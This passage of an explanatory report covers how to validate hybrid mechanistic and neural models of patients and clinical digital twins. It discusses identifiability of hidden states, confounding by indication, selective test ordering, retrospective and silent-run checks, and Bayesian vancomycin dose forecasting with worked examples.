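Often the equations would allow a hidden state to be recovered, but the data are too limited. Loman and Baker simulated two substances, X and Y, each of which stimulates production of the other. When they measured only X, their models fitted X well but estimated Y incorrectly, and repeated fits gave different estimates of Y. Measuring both substances solved the problem, even with noisier data. Measuring X alone also worked, but only with far more frequent and precise readings. A hospital may therefore learn more from one assay of a new kind than from many extra readings of the usual kind.

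Two checks help show whether the data determine a hidden state, and neither requires measuring it. To compute a profile likelihood, researchers fix a coefficient at a series of values, refit everything else each time and plot how well the model fits. A flat curve means that the data have no bearing on the coefficient, a broad plateau means that they are too weak to determine it, and a sharp peak means that they do determine it, provided the equations are right. The second check is to train the model many times and compare the functions it learns. If runs that fit well learn very different functions, the data do not determine the answer. Similar functions do not prove that they do, because every run may share the same bias. Both checks could be applied to the COVID-19 model without new assays, though the first takes a lot of computing.

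Neural networks add another difficulty because they can scramble their hidden variables and unscramble them in the next step without changing the output. *HAPI-EP* (2026) explains the problem this way for a digital model of the heart's electrical activity. In *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models*, Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues (2026) study the consequences for models that combine physics with neural networks. They find that the physics part would usually be identifiable by itself, but that a flexible network can dominate it during training.

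In one experiment, Ye and colleagues simulated a pendulum with friction and an external force. The hybrid models were given only the equation of an ideal pendulum and had to learn the rest. An existing hybrid reproduced the observed swings with a mean squared error of 0.027, slightly better than the new method's 0.029. When the models predicted a new swing by the same pendulum from a different starting position, the existing hybrid's error was 1.74 and the new method's was 0.069. The existing hybrid's fit to the observed swings didn't indicate how poorly it would predict the new one.

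Ye and colleagues suggest using such new situations as a substitute test when nobody knows the true hidden values. In medicine, that might mean predicting the same patient's readings after a change of treatment. This is a good idea, but it wouldn't catch the rescaled immune variable, because the rescaled model makes the same predictions as the original in every situation.

Their method recovers the neural variables by training on groups of records that share the same underlying system. For the pendulum, the theory requires at least seven different systems, and in the experiment the recovery score passed 0.85 at seven and levelled off from eight. Even with enough systems, the method is guaranteed to recover the neural variables only up to a linear transformation, so their units remain undetermined. It also requires knowing which records come from the same system, which is harder for a patient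 whose illness changes from day to day than for a pendulum.

*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) reports the opposite failure in models of a nerve cell, which recovered a hidden variable almost perfectly (*R*² above 0.99) but learned rules for how it changes that agreed poorly with the true ones. A clinical model could likewise match today's assay and still mispredict the effect of a different dose. According to *Rethinking World Models for Biosignals* (2026), identifying such rules depends on assumptions about the system and on how much the actions in the data vary. If every patient in a database received 6 milligrams a day, the records would provide little information about the effect of 12.

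### What expert equations and priors add

Qian and colleagues accept that, without informative priors, hidden variables can usually be identified only up to certain transformations. They say their hybrid model differs because its expert variables follow known equations and have priors based on domain knowledge. Both restrictions rule out many curves that a pure neural network could produce.

The layout of their model gives this reply some force. Loman and colleagues describe a common design where it fails completely:

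$$\frac{dX}{dt}=f(X)-dX$$

When a neural network learns the production *f* and the decay rate *d* is unknown, *d* can go up by 1 and the network can add *X* to its output, leaving the equation unchanged. Even perfect data on *X* therefore cannot determine *f* or *d*, and the hybrid contributes no more mechanistic knowledge than a fully learned model. In the COVID-19 model, the neural variables do not enter the expert equations, so a network cannot compensate for a wrong decay rate in this way. But Qian and colleagues suggest using a neural network to replace an expert equation that has the wrong form, which could easily introduce the same ambiguity.

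Modest prior knowledge can greatly improve estimates of hidden states. Loman and Baker simulated a chain of four substances, each of which slows production of the next, and measured only the last. An unconstrained neural network made large errors in estimating the other three. Requiring the learned function to decrease steadily reduced the errors, and adding upper and lower limits made the estimates accurate. However, the simulation used the function's true limits, and Loman and Baker acknowledge that researchers may not have such tight limits in practice.

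The results also depend on which equations the builder starts from. In *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, Su, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models only the number of infected people in simulated epidemics. When recovered people stayed immune, adding the epidemic equations to the training was enough for accurate forecasts. When immunity faded, the same approach gave wrong estimates for the unobserved groups. A different hybrid, which built the equations into the model and learned their rates, worked with fading immunity in simulations but failed on real influenza data with several waves. Su and colleagues attribute this failure to seasons and other influences that cannot be inferred from infection counts alone.

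Their own model forecast better, and they report that its inferred rates fell within the true ranges. The result for the rates is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they limited the network's output to a set range for each disease.

Wrong equations can even make an estimate look more certain. In another of Loman and Baker's simulations, one model assumed that infections rose in proportion to the number of infected people, when they did not. It fitted the infection data closely but predicted too large an outbreak, and it gave a narrow range for the recovery rate that was centred on the wrong value. The error was modest, and replacing the assumed formula with a neural network removed the bias with almost no loss of precision. But in a simulated insect population, the same kind of replacement made the hidden stage much harder to predict.

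Some developers therefore claim less for their models. *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes* (2026), which uses propofol as one of its examples, calls its inferred parameters "effective parameters" and warns against reading them as the true ones. They help the model predict, which is a good use for them but doesn't justify displaying one on a monitor as a drug level.

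The builders' reply holds if the equations include every process that matters in the patients being studied and the priors come from measurements in similar patients. Both conditions are realistic for many drugs in blood, where pharmacologists have measured volumes and clearances in earlier patients. The immune variable meets neither condition, because its equations omit bacterial infection and its prior does not come from interferon assays. More data will not correct a prior on a quantity that the data cannot determine. An easy check for this problem is to raise the prior's mean from 10 to 100, retrain the model and see whether the immune curves rise tenfold.

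### Tests that exist because someone ordered them

So far, we have taken the measurements as given. In a hospital, however, a laboratory result exists because a clinician ordered the test, often because something about the patient looked wrong. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how this affects models that learn from hospital records.

Shahin and colleagues use lactate as their main example, a blood test that clinicians often order when they suspect sepsis. If 40 of 100 patients have a lactate result, the other 60 might all have normal lactate because their clinicians judged well, or 20 of them might have high lactate that nobody suspected. The records would be identical in both cases. The paper proves that when ordering depends on the quantity itself, researchers cannot determine its distribution among untested patients from the records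 alone. Collecting more records under the same ordering habits would not help. Researchers can avoid this problem by assuming that ordering is independent of lactate given everything else in the record, but clinicians choose whom to test based on what they expect the lactate level to be.

Software usually needs a number in every cell, so developers may enter −1 when no test was done. The "lactate" column then also records whether a clinician was worried enough to order the test. This can be very useful for forecasting. Shahin and colleagues cite earlier research in which, for most common laboratory tests, whether and when the test was ordered predicted three-year survival, regardless of the result. But a clinician who reads the model's output as pure physiology may mistake a colleague's suspicion for independent confirmation of their own.

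Qian and colleagues recognise that doctors measure sicker patients more often. They propose either modelling the timing of measurements or giving the network a list of which values are missing. Either method could improve forecasts, but it would not recover unmeasured values.

Hospitals have different habits, but biology should be the same at all of them. Shahin and colleagues show that comparing hospitals can test this assumption only together with two others, and cannot prove it. The others are that neither the order nor the estimate affects the outcome by itself, and that patients with the same model estimate have the same mix of true states at every hospital. If all three hold, patients with the same estimate should have the same outcomes at every hospital. A reliable difference between hospitals therefore shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. Outcomes can also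 match without shared biology, because differences between hospitals can cancel out among patients with the same estimate. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, so repeated agreement is still some evidence of shared biology.

Their worked example has two hospitals and a model that flags patients as high-risk. The flag is wrong for 10% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without. At both hospitals, 80% of patients with sepsis die and 20% of the others do (the figures are deliberately stylised). Per 100 patients:

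| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 30 | 70 |
| Flagged, with sepsis | 27 | 63 |
| Flagged, without sepsis | 7 | 3 |
| Deaths among flagged patients | 23 of 34 (67.65%) | 51 of 66 (77.27%) |

Flagged patients die more often at hospital B than at hospital A, by 9.6 percentage points, because a flag at B is more likely to be correct. Sepsis is equally deadly at both. With suitable death rates, the records would be the same if the flag were never wrong, 34 patients at A and 66 at B had sepsis, and B's care were worse. Moving a patient with sepsis from A to B would then raise the risk of death by 9.6 points, whereas in the first case it would not change the risk. About 340 flagged patients per hospital would usually be enough to detect the gap, but no sample size would show which explanation is correct.

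Outside information about the flag's accuracy would help. If a separate study showed that the flag is wrong only 5% of the time, shared biology could produce a gap of at most 7.5 points, so something else would have to contribute to the observed gap of 9.6 points.

Testing every patient removes the distortion from selective ordering, but not the difference in patient mix. Shahin and colleagues give two sets of conditions under which routine tests do settle whether biology is shared:

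- **One exact test.** The test captures everything about the patient's physiology that affects the outcome, every hospital uses the same assay, and every physiological state occurs at every hospital. Researchers can then compare outcomes between hospitals at each test result.
- **Two imperfect tests.** The true state is either present or absent, and its frequency differs between two hospitals. Both tests are better than chance and equally accurate at both hospitals. Once the true state and the hospital are known, neither test result gives any information about the other or about the outcome.

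Researchers cannot confirm these conditions from the records, but laboratory scientists may know enough about the assays to justify assuming them. That is hard to imagine for "immune activity", because no single test captures it and it is not simply present or absent. The two kinds of interferon test that Nombel and colleagues compared might work as a pair for the narrower state of "interferon response", but laboratories would first have to show that the tests' errors are unrelated.

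Shahin and colleagues' framework assumes that testing does not itself change the outcome, and they note that the problem takes a different form when a result triggers treatment. This poses another difficulty for drug levels, which are mostly tested in order to adjust treatment. Hospitals could partly address this by varying the timing of tests, at random or by protocol, which would supply information that ordinary records lack.

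### Claims about groups and claims about one patient

Even if a model identified every hidden state correctly, nobody could observe how the same patient would have fared under the other treatment. Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, considers simulators that produce both outcomes for each patient, one with treatment and one without, and separates the claims that data can test from those that rest on assumptions:

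| Claim from the simulator | Can data test it? |
|---|---|
| Average effect of treatment in a population | Yes |
| Average effect in a subgroup | Yes |
| Effect in one particular patient | No |
| Share of patients who benefit or suffer harm | No, though data can set limits |

The obvious test is to compare each patient's simulated outcome under the treatment they received with their real outcome. Laudy stresses that accuracy on this test can only be assumed to extend to the other treatment, since a simulator could predict every observed outcome correctly and still be wrong about every outcome under the treatment not given. A stricter test is to compare simulated treatment effects with those in a randomised trial.

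Even then, the data cannot determine the last two rows of the table. In Laudy's example, the average outcome is 6 with treatment and 5 without, on a scale where higher is better, and both outcomes have a standard deviation of 2. One simulator assumes that patients who do well with treatment would mostly have done well without it (a correlation of 0.9), which implies that 87% benefit. Another assumes a correlation of −0.5, which implies that 61% benefit and 39% are harmed. Both simulators match every outcome that a trial could observe.

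Laudy puts the share who benefit between 60% and 100%, but the lower limit holds only if the two outcomes jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution. Without that assumption, the lower limit drops to about 20%. The two outcome curves overlap by about 80%, so the same trial results could arise if treatment did nothing for 80% of patients and helped the other 20% a lot.

No data can directly test the suggestion that patient A could do without dexamethasone, because it is a claim about one patient. A randomised trial with one fixed version of the model could test the related claim that, as a group, patients whose immune activity the model predicts will fall do as well without the drug as with it. The missing unit of immune activity would not matter in such a trial, because rescaling the curve does not change whether it falls.

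## Tests on past patient records

Hospitals already hold records of the treatments and outcomes of thousands of patients. Testing a model on these records costs far less than a trial and puts nobody at risk, so developers usually start there, and many go no further. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for models that learn how patients change over time. Only 14 studies met its strict definition, and the paper describes most current work in the field as retrospective, limited to one task or preclinical.

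### How a retrospective test works

To validate a model retrospectively, researchers test it on patients whose records they did not use to build it. They give the model the early part of each record, such as the first 24 hours, and have it forecast the rest. They then score the forecast against what the staff recorded. They can repeat the test at another hospital without refitting the model.

Predictions of yes-or-no events such as death are usually scored by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a patient who has the event above one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A gain of 0.1 means that the model puts 10 more of every 100 such pairs in the right order. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave it unchanged, even though clinicians would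 then see a 3% risk of death where the real risk was 30%.

A model's measured performance can change when it is tested at a second hospital. The developer of an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system, reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. An independent team found 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays, according to *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026). A model may also score well partly by detecting that a clinician is already worried, as with the lactate orders. To address this, the paper scores only forecasts made before clinicians recognised the illness. In its test on sepsis, this lowered the AUROC only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

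Tests on past records can score a model only on what staff recorded, so a good score for C-reactive protein does not validate the immune activity that the model inferred in predicting that protein. If the model infers a drug's level in blood, researchers can sometimes check that level by choosing records that include assays of the drug.

Many developers do not report basic checks of their models. *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* (Tudor, Shargo and colleagues, 2025) examined 149 studies that claimed to create or evaluate a digital twin, defined as a model of one patient that takes in that patient's new data and informs decisions. Only 18 of the models fitted this definition, and none of the five immune models did. Only 2 of the 149 studies mentioned verification (whether the software solves its equations correctly), validation (whether the model matches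 real patients) and uncertainty quantification (how far off each estimate might be). Tudor and colleagues counted explicit mentions, so some of the other 147 teams may have tested their models without using those words.

### Whether a model learns from new readings

ICare-DT, a digital twin of intensive-care patients, has undergone unusually thorough retrospective tests. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026, *ICare-DT*) trained it on 140,473 stays from a database covering 208 American hospitals. Every hour, a neural network condenses the patient's record so far into 64 numbers that represent the patient's state but have no medical names. The model uses these numbers to forecast whether heart rate or breathing rate will rise above its average among the training patients, or whether oxygen saturation (which the database records in two ways) will fall below its average. Li and colleagues acknowledge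 that crossing an average is not a medical emergency.

A digital twin should forecast better as it receives more readings. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing two forecasts that the same model made for the same hours. For hours 13 to 18, for example, one forecast used the first 6 hours of the stay and the other used the first 12. In all 12 combinations of vital sign and time window they tested, the forecast that used more hours of data had the higher AUROC, by 0.073 to 0.153.

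Some of that gain could come from forecasting at closer range, since hour 13 is one hour away from hour 12 but seven away from hour 6. Li and colleagues ran two controls to find out:

- **Withholding the new hours.** They repeated the hour-6 values up to hour 12 and marked them as unmeasured. Forecasts that used the real readings were better by 0.080 to 0.146.
- **Swapping in another patient's hours.** They replaced the new hours with those of the patient whose state at hour 6 was most similar. Forecasts that used the patient's own readings were better by 0.111 to 0.185.

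The control with withheld hours somewhat exaggerates the value of new data. Its repeated values contain the same information as the first six hours, yet its forecasts were up to 0.036 worse than the original hour-6 forecasts because the training data contained no such records.

A bigger weakness is that the swap shows the gain comes from the patient's own measurements, but not whether it comes from the latest one alone. Even without a model, the patient's own last reading was a better guide than the other patient's by 0.115 to 0.188, about the same margin as with the model.

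### Comparing a model with the last measured value

The last measured value is therefore the baseline to beat. It requires no learning, because one can forecast whose heart rate will rise above the average by ranking the patients by their current heart rate. On test patients from its own database, ICare-DT did better than this baseline in 11 of 12 settings, with a median advantage of 0.044. But on another set of patients from that database, a standard method that adds up many small decision trees did slightly better than ICare-DT, even though Li and colleagues had not tuned the standard method.

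They then ran the unchanged model on 14,211 stays from MIMIC-IV, the database that Backes and colleagues used for their sepsis model. Only nine settings were possible there:

| Comparison in the second database | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the model's own hour-6 forecast | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Against the patient's last measured value | 1 | 6 | 2 |

The second row suggests that a nurse with a list of current vital signs could do about as well as the model, although the first row alone makes the model appear to have transferred well. This may be partly because the databases record different things. The input for arterial oxygen saturation has a value in 49% of hours in the original database but only 1% in MIMIC-IV, where it comes only from blood samples.

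Refitting everything on MIMIC-IV helped a little. When Li and colleagues added the twin's state to the decision-tree method, the AUROC for kidney injury rose by 0.0035, or about one more correctly ordered pair in 300. The gain for low blood pressure was not significant.

ICare-DT also shows why validation needs to check predicted probabilities as well as ranking. It ranked patients by their risk of dying within 48 hours fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.798, but its average forecast was 0.23%, while 2.6% of the patients died. Part of this gap is intended, because the forecast counts only deaths that happen before a vital sign crosses its average. Still, a clinician who read the forecast as the overall risk of death would greatly underestimate that risk.

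The last-value problem also affects a commercial product, the Hypotension Prediction Index, which uses the pressure wave in an artery to warn of low blood pressure during surgery. In validation studies, it had a pooled AUROC of 0.89 for warnings 5 to 15 minutes ahead. But *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* explains that the developers used the outcome when selecting the training data, so the model mostly learned to rely on the current blood pressure. In a study of 100 surgical patients, the index had a correlation of 0.99 with the blood pressure at the same moment, which the anaesthetist's monitor already shows.

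### Why records mislead about treatment

A model that forecasts well may still give bad advice on treatment, because clinicians do not choose treatments at random. They often treat the sickest patients most aggressively, which can make a helpful drug look harmful. This distortion is called confounding by indication. In the following invented example, the drug prevents a fifth of deaths among both severely ill and less ill patients:

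| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 60 of 150 (40%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Less ill | 4 of 50 (8%) | 15 of 150 (10%) |
| All | 64 of 200 (32%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

Suppose the record does not include severity, perhaps because clinicians judged it from how the patient looked. The best possible forecast is a 32% risk of death for treated patients and 20% for untreated ones. These figures would be perfectly calibrated, even at a second hospital with the same kinds of patients and the same treatment habits. But a clinician who used them to choose a treatment would withhold the drug from everyone, and the death rate would rise from 26% to 30%. Giving the drug to everyone would have lowered it to 24%.

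*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) shows that this limit is general. Without further assumptions, even infinitely many records cannot establish how patients would fare under a treatment plan unless every patient received it. The usual assumption is that the records include everything that influenced both the clinician's choice and the outcome, but they rarely do.

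Records can still prove a model wrong. In the example, 64 of the 400 patients died after receiving the drug. If all 400 had received it, those 64 would still have died, and anywhere from none to all of the 200 untreated patients might have died too. The risk of death with treatment is therefore between 16% and 66%. This range rules out a digital twin that forecasts 12%, however the clinicians chose whom to treat, but it doesn't rule out one that forecasts 32%, even though the true risk is 24%.

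Cornish and colleagues extended this kind of limit to sequences of treatments and used it to test Pulse, an open-source simulator of human physiology. They compared Pulse with the records of about 11,000 patients with sepsis, testing 1,442 hypotheses about the first four hours in intensive care. They found errors in 10 of the 14 quantities they examined. For example, Pulse's chloride levels were too low and its sodium levels were too high.

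Simply comparing Pulse's output with the recorded values would have been misleading. For blood bicarbonate, the limits refuted a simulation close to the recorded averages but not another that was further away. This can happen because the limits depend on how many similar patients received the treatment as well as how those patients fared.

Confounding can also bias the score itself. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used the records of 44,894 South Korean stroke patients to train a program that chooses among six drug strategies for preventing clots. The program's choices seemed slightly better than the physicians' when judged mainly by disability three months later (p = 0.0002), and this advantage passed a standard check for unmeasured confounding. But disability after a stroke depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Rhee therefore predicted each patient's outcome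 from information available before treatment, and scored only the difference between the actual and the predicted outcome. The advantage shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.29).

Correcting for confounding by guessing its direction is hard, especially with steroids, which clinicians may give to the sickest patients or withhold from them for fear of infection. Mao and Li (2025), in *Confounding by indication and exposure misclassification may undermine corticosteroid effect estimates*, suspected withholding in a study of severe alcohol-related hepatitis that had found no survival benefit from steroids. The patients who received steroids had been less ill to begin with. This would normally make steroids look better than they are, so withholding is an odd explanation for the result, though errors in recording who received steroids might have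 hidden a benefit. Dumas, Gasperment and Ait-Oufella (2025), who wrote the study, agreed in *Response letter to "Confounding by indication and exposure misclassification"* that nobody should read their findings as an argument against steroids.

Careful analysis can reduce confounding, but it may leave a wide range of possible effects. Earlier studies of albumin infusions in intensive-care patients with heart failure had findings ranging from significantly more deaths to significantly fewer. *Early albumin administration and mortality in ICU patients with heart failure* used stricter methods, imitating a trial with the records of 1,308 patients. It estimated that albumin raised 28-day mortality by 2.2 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 7.6-point decrease to a 12.0-point increase.

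### Planting known effects in real records

Ordinary records never show one patient's outcome both with and without a drug. Li and colleagues got around this by planting responses of known size in real records. They took 400 stays and added simulated doses of phenylephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, along with simulated effects on heart rate. In simplified form, the planted response is

$$e_t=0.8\,e_{t-1}+a_{t-2},\qquad s_t=-11.25\,\tanh\!\left(\zeta\,\frac{e_t}{1+e_t}\right)$$

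*a* is 1 in any hour with a dose and 0 otherwise. Each dose begins to act after two hours, and its remaining influence, *e*, then shrinks by a fifth every hour. The change in heart rate, *s*, cannot exceed 11.25 beats per minute. The trait *ζ* differs between patients and can be negative, so the drug slows some hearts and speeds up others.

The simulated patients received doses at various times over about two days, then went 36 hours without the drug. Li and colleagues used a range of learning methods to predict how each patient's heart rate would respond to continuous dosing. No patient in the data had received continuous dosing after such a break, so the methods had to infer each patient's sensitivity from the earlier doses and apply it to a new dosing regime.

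Predicting no effect for every patient gives a typical error of about 3.5 beats per minute, and none of the 16 standard methods did better. The 16 included the Causal Transformer and G-Net, two neural networks designed for treatments that change over time. Most predictions had almost no correlation with the true effects. Predictions from two simpler models had correlations of 0.20 to 0.31, but in two of the three sets of records they exaggerated the differences between patients more than twofold.

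One further method succeeded without being given any true effects. Li and colleagues supplied it with the form of the response equation, the spread of *ζ* among patients and the rule for when a heart rate is recorded. Its typical error was 2.7 to 2.9 beats per minute. This improvement was modest, but it shows that the records contained information about individual responses that the standard methods failed to extract.

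This result gives some support to hybrid models like that of Qian and colleagues, which also use expert equations to describe how patients respond to a drug. However, the successful method used the exact equations that had generated the data. For real patients, the equations would have to come from another source, such as dosing studies, and the test does not show how the method performs when they are wrong.

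How well a model can recover a response also depends on how often staff measure it. Li and colleagues trained some models directly on the true effects, which is impossible with real patients, to see how much information the records contained. These models recovered part of the effect on heart rate, whose recorded value changes in 57% of hours. They did not reliably recover a planted effect on creatinine at any size tested, and the recorded value of creatinine changes in only 4% of hours. A daily CRP test would also give a new value in about 4% of hours, so a patient's immune response to a steroid would probably be at least as hard to infer from CRP alone.

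Records may still be useful for comparing treatments that many patients have received, despite the failure of the 16 methods. Li and colleagues designed their question to lie outside the data. They also tried a question about the dosing period, but too few patients were comparable, so they cannot tell whether the methods or the lack of suitable data was at fault. Their simulation was only moderately realistic. A check meant to detect artificial records missed a shift of 15 beats per minute in everyone's heart rate.

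When a clinician asks about an untried schedule, the model's prediction may be no better than assuming that all patients respond alike, unless there is outside evidence for how the response carries over from one schedule to another.

Li and colleagues also built a method that had to learn the response from the data. It worked well on fully simulated patients, where its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the true effects. They then ran a placebo check on copies of the real records with simulated doses but no planted response. The predicted effects should have almost vanished, but they varied 0.43 to 1.05 times as much as in the records with a planted response, exceeding the preset limit of 0.25. The method may have mistaken slow drift in heart rate for a response to the drug. Li and colleagues stopped there and did not score it against the planted effects.

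### Checks to ask for

Researchers could run each of these checks on the COVID-19 model without a single new blood sample:

| Check | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Trivial baseline | Carry each patient's last CRP forward and compare it with the model's forecast |
| Test fixed in advance | Publish the outcomes, comparisons and pass mark before scoring |
| Planted effect | Add a simulated steroid response of known size to real records and try to recover it |
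| Placebo | Enter fictitious dexamethasone doses for untreated patients |
| Second site | Run the unchanged model on patients outside the Dutch database |

The COVID-19 model would probably fail the placebo check. In its equations, dexamethasone in the lung always dampens immune activity, so a fictitious dose would lower the model's estimate of immune activity just as a real one does. The falls in this estimate after patients B and C received the drug are therefore very weak evidence that it was working.

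Researchers who don't fix a test in advance can easily choose the comparison that flatters their model. Before scoring ICare-DT on MIMIC-IV, Li and colleagues committed to both comparisons and to the sentences they would use to report each possible result. This is much stricter than usual, but they registered the plan only internally and already knew the results of earlier analyses of the same test records. A test by an outside team on unseen patients would be more convincing.

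### From old records to current patients

A model that passes these checks may still perform worse on later patients. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. All four had passed validation, and nobody retrained them or changed their settings, but all four declined in performance. Calibration deteriorated first, often before any detectable change in how well the systems ranked patients. The decline was more closely linked to missing or late data than to changes in the patients. Four systems are too few to establish a general cause, but hospitals can easily monitor missing data without waiting for patient outcomes.

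A pilot trial described in *Year in Review 2025* randomly assigned 150 patients having lung surgery to standard care or to a treatment plan triggered by the Hypotension Prediction Index. The plan reduced low blood pressure, but 5 of 75 patients in that group developed kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 who received standard care. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit or a harm.

*Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* combines a larger body of evidence, which suggests that using the index reduces the time patients spend with low blood pressure by about 16 minutes per operation. The comparison was with standard monitoring, so an alarm set to go off at a slightly higher blood pressure might achieve the same reduction.

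*Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports that the AUROC of a model that predicts death after surgery fell only modestly in live use. Before anyone relies on a model, a hospital can check for such a fall by running the model silently on current patients' data, without showing clinicians the output. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a three-month silent run of a system that looks for immune side effects in clinical notes. The system performed worse than it had on old records, and its severity grades matched those of human reviewers in 62% of 884 notes. For models of hidden states, a silent run also lets the hospital take the extra blood samples that old records lack.

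## Checking estimates against a few blood tests

When the hidden state is a drug level in blood, a silent run can test the software's estimates directly. The software forecasts a level, a nurse draws blood, and the laboratory measures the actual level. But hospitals usually have only a few assays per patient, and the software needs some of them to make its estimate.

### From one assay to a new dose

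A hypothetical intensive-care patient receives 2,000 milligrams of vancomycin a day by continuous infusion. Before any blood test, a population pharmacokinetic model estimates the patient's clearance at 4 litres an hour. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm of clearance, or log-spread, is 0.4, so about two-thirds of similar patients have a clearance between 2.7 and 6.0 litres an hour.

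Once the level has settled, the drug leaves the blood as fast as it enters, so

$$C=\frac{2000/24}{CL}=\frac{83.3}{CL},\qquad AUC=\frac{2000}{CL}$$

A clearance of 4 gives a level of 20.8 milligrams per litre and a daily exposure of 500, the middle of the 400 to 600 target range in Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Guidelines for monitoring vancomycin concentrations in adult patients* (2020).

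The laboratory then reports a level of 30, with a log-error of 0.2, so about two-thirds of such readings fall within roughly 20% of the true level. The log-error covers the laboratory's own imprecision and anything else that makes a single reading stray from the equation, such as a wrongly recorded sampling time. Bayesian forecasting combines the model and the assay as follows:

1. Taken at face value, a level of 30 implies a clearance of 83.3/30 = 2.78.
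2. Each piece of information gets a weight of one divided by its squared spread. This is 1/0.4² = 6.25 for the population model and 1/0.2² = 25 for the assay, so the assay counts for 25/31.25, or 80%.
3. The weighted average of the logarithms is 0.2 × ln 4 + 0.8 × ln 2.78 = 1.095, which corresponds to a clearance of 2.99 litres an hour.
4. The log-spread of the new estimate is 1/√31.25 = 0.179, less than half of what it was before the assay.

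The estimated level is now 83.3/2.99 = 27.9. Dividing and multiplying it by e^(1.96 × 0.179) = 1.42 gives a 95% interval of about 20 to 40. The estimated exposure is about 670, with an interval of 470 to 950.

If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 73% chance that the exposure is above 600. Studies disagree about the level at which vancomycin starts to endanger the kidneys, but the pharmacist Lina Meng says the data converge around 650. Cutting the dose to 1,500 milligrams a day would lower the estimated exposure to 500, with a 74% chance of being in the target range. Before the blood test, the original dose had only a 39% chance of being in that range, so adjusting the dose after a single test nearly doubles the chance.

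Real software handles several assays and several unknowns at once. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Performance of Bayesian Methods to Forecast Vancomycin Concentration*, write out the usual formula. The software looks for the patient's parameters *θ* that minimise

$$\sum_j\frac{\big(C_j-f(\theta,t_j)\big)^2}{\sigma_j^2}+\sum_k\frac{(\theta_k-\theta_k^{pop})^2}{\omega_k^2}$$

The first sum grows as the predicted levels *f* move away from the measured levels *C*<sub>j</sub>, and the second grows as the parameters move away from the population's typical values. The example has one assay and one parameter, and minimising the formula on the logarithmic scale gives exactly 2.99.

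The timing of the sample matters a lot. If a patient's clearance is 3 litres per hour, the volume of distribution is 63 litres and there was no loading dose, the drug level after 24 hours is only 68% of its steady level. Someone who mistook that reading for the steady level would overestimate clearance by almost half and might raise a dose that is already too high. Software that models the actual times avoids this mistake, provided the nurse recorded them correctly.

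The estimate also depends on which population model the hospital chose. *Systematic Review of Vancomycin Population Pharmacokinetic Models in Critically Ill Patients* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 models for adults in intensive care. Among the simplest type, typical clearance ranged from 1.66 to 7.23 litres an hour. Using those two values in the example, with the same spreads, gives a predicted exposure that ranges from 277 to 1,205 before the assay and from 595 to 798 after it. The assay removes most of the disagreement, but the lower estimate is inside the target range and the higher one is far above it. This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the typical values belong to patients with different kidney function, and a pharmacist would consider that when choosing a model.

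### How to score a forecast

For each assay, the percentage prediction error is

$$PE=\frac{\text{predicted}-\text{measured}}{\text{measured}}\times100$$

Researchers usually summarize the prediction error in two ways. The median prediction error measures bias, which is whether the forecasts are generally too high or too low. The median absolute prediction error, calculated without the signs, measures imprecision, which is how far off a typical forecast is. For example, errors of −30, −10, +5, +20 and +40% have a median of +5% and a median absolute value of 20%. A low bias doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, since large errors in both directions can cancel out. An imprecision of 20% means that at least half the forecasts were off by 20% or more, possibly by much more.

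Neither summary tests the software's stated uncertainty. For that, researchers count how many measurements fall inside the forecast intervals, which is called coverage.

The intervals must be for the next reading. In the worked example, the range of 20 to 40 is for the patient's underlying level, and the next reading will have its own error. Adding that error widens the 95% interval to about 17 to 47. If researchers mistakenly scored the narrower range, it would contain only 81% of the next readings even if the model were perfect.

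Coverage takes many assays to measure. The standard error of an observed coverage *p* from *n* independent assays is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{50}}\approx0.04$$

With 50 assays, correctly calibrated 90% intervals could easily show coverage anywhere from 82% to 98%. Intervals that really cover only 82% would show coverage of 90% or more about one time in eleven. Reducing the standard error of the measured coverage to 2 percentage points takes 225 assays, and more if several come from the same patient, because errors within a patient tend to be similar.

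### Why the next assay has to be the test

An assay used to produce an estimate cannot also test that estimate. Suppose the laboratory had mixed up two tubes and the reading of 30 belonged to another patient. The software would still have moved its estimate to 27.9, and the fit would look excellent because the estimate is within 7% of the reading. Only the patient's next assay could reveal the error.

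Xu and colleagues tested three of the vancomycin models on 30 patients from a Chinese hospital, who had 46 assays between them. When the models used only the patients' characteristics and doses, the mean absolute errors were 62%, 90% and 105%, and none met the acceptance criteria. The predictions looked much better when the software was also given the patients' assays, but those were the same assays it was predicting. Xu and colleagues rightly do not count this as validation, and they warn that sparse samples can produce "apparent matches".

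The fair procedure is to give the software the first assay, have it forecast the second, then give it both and have it forecast the third. The test is harder if the dose changes between assays, because the software then has to predict the response to the change.

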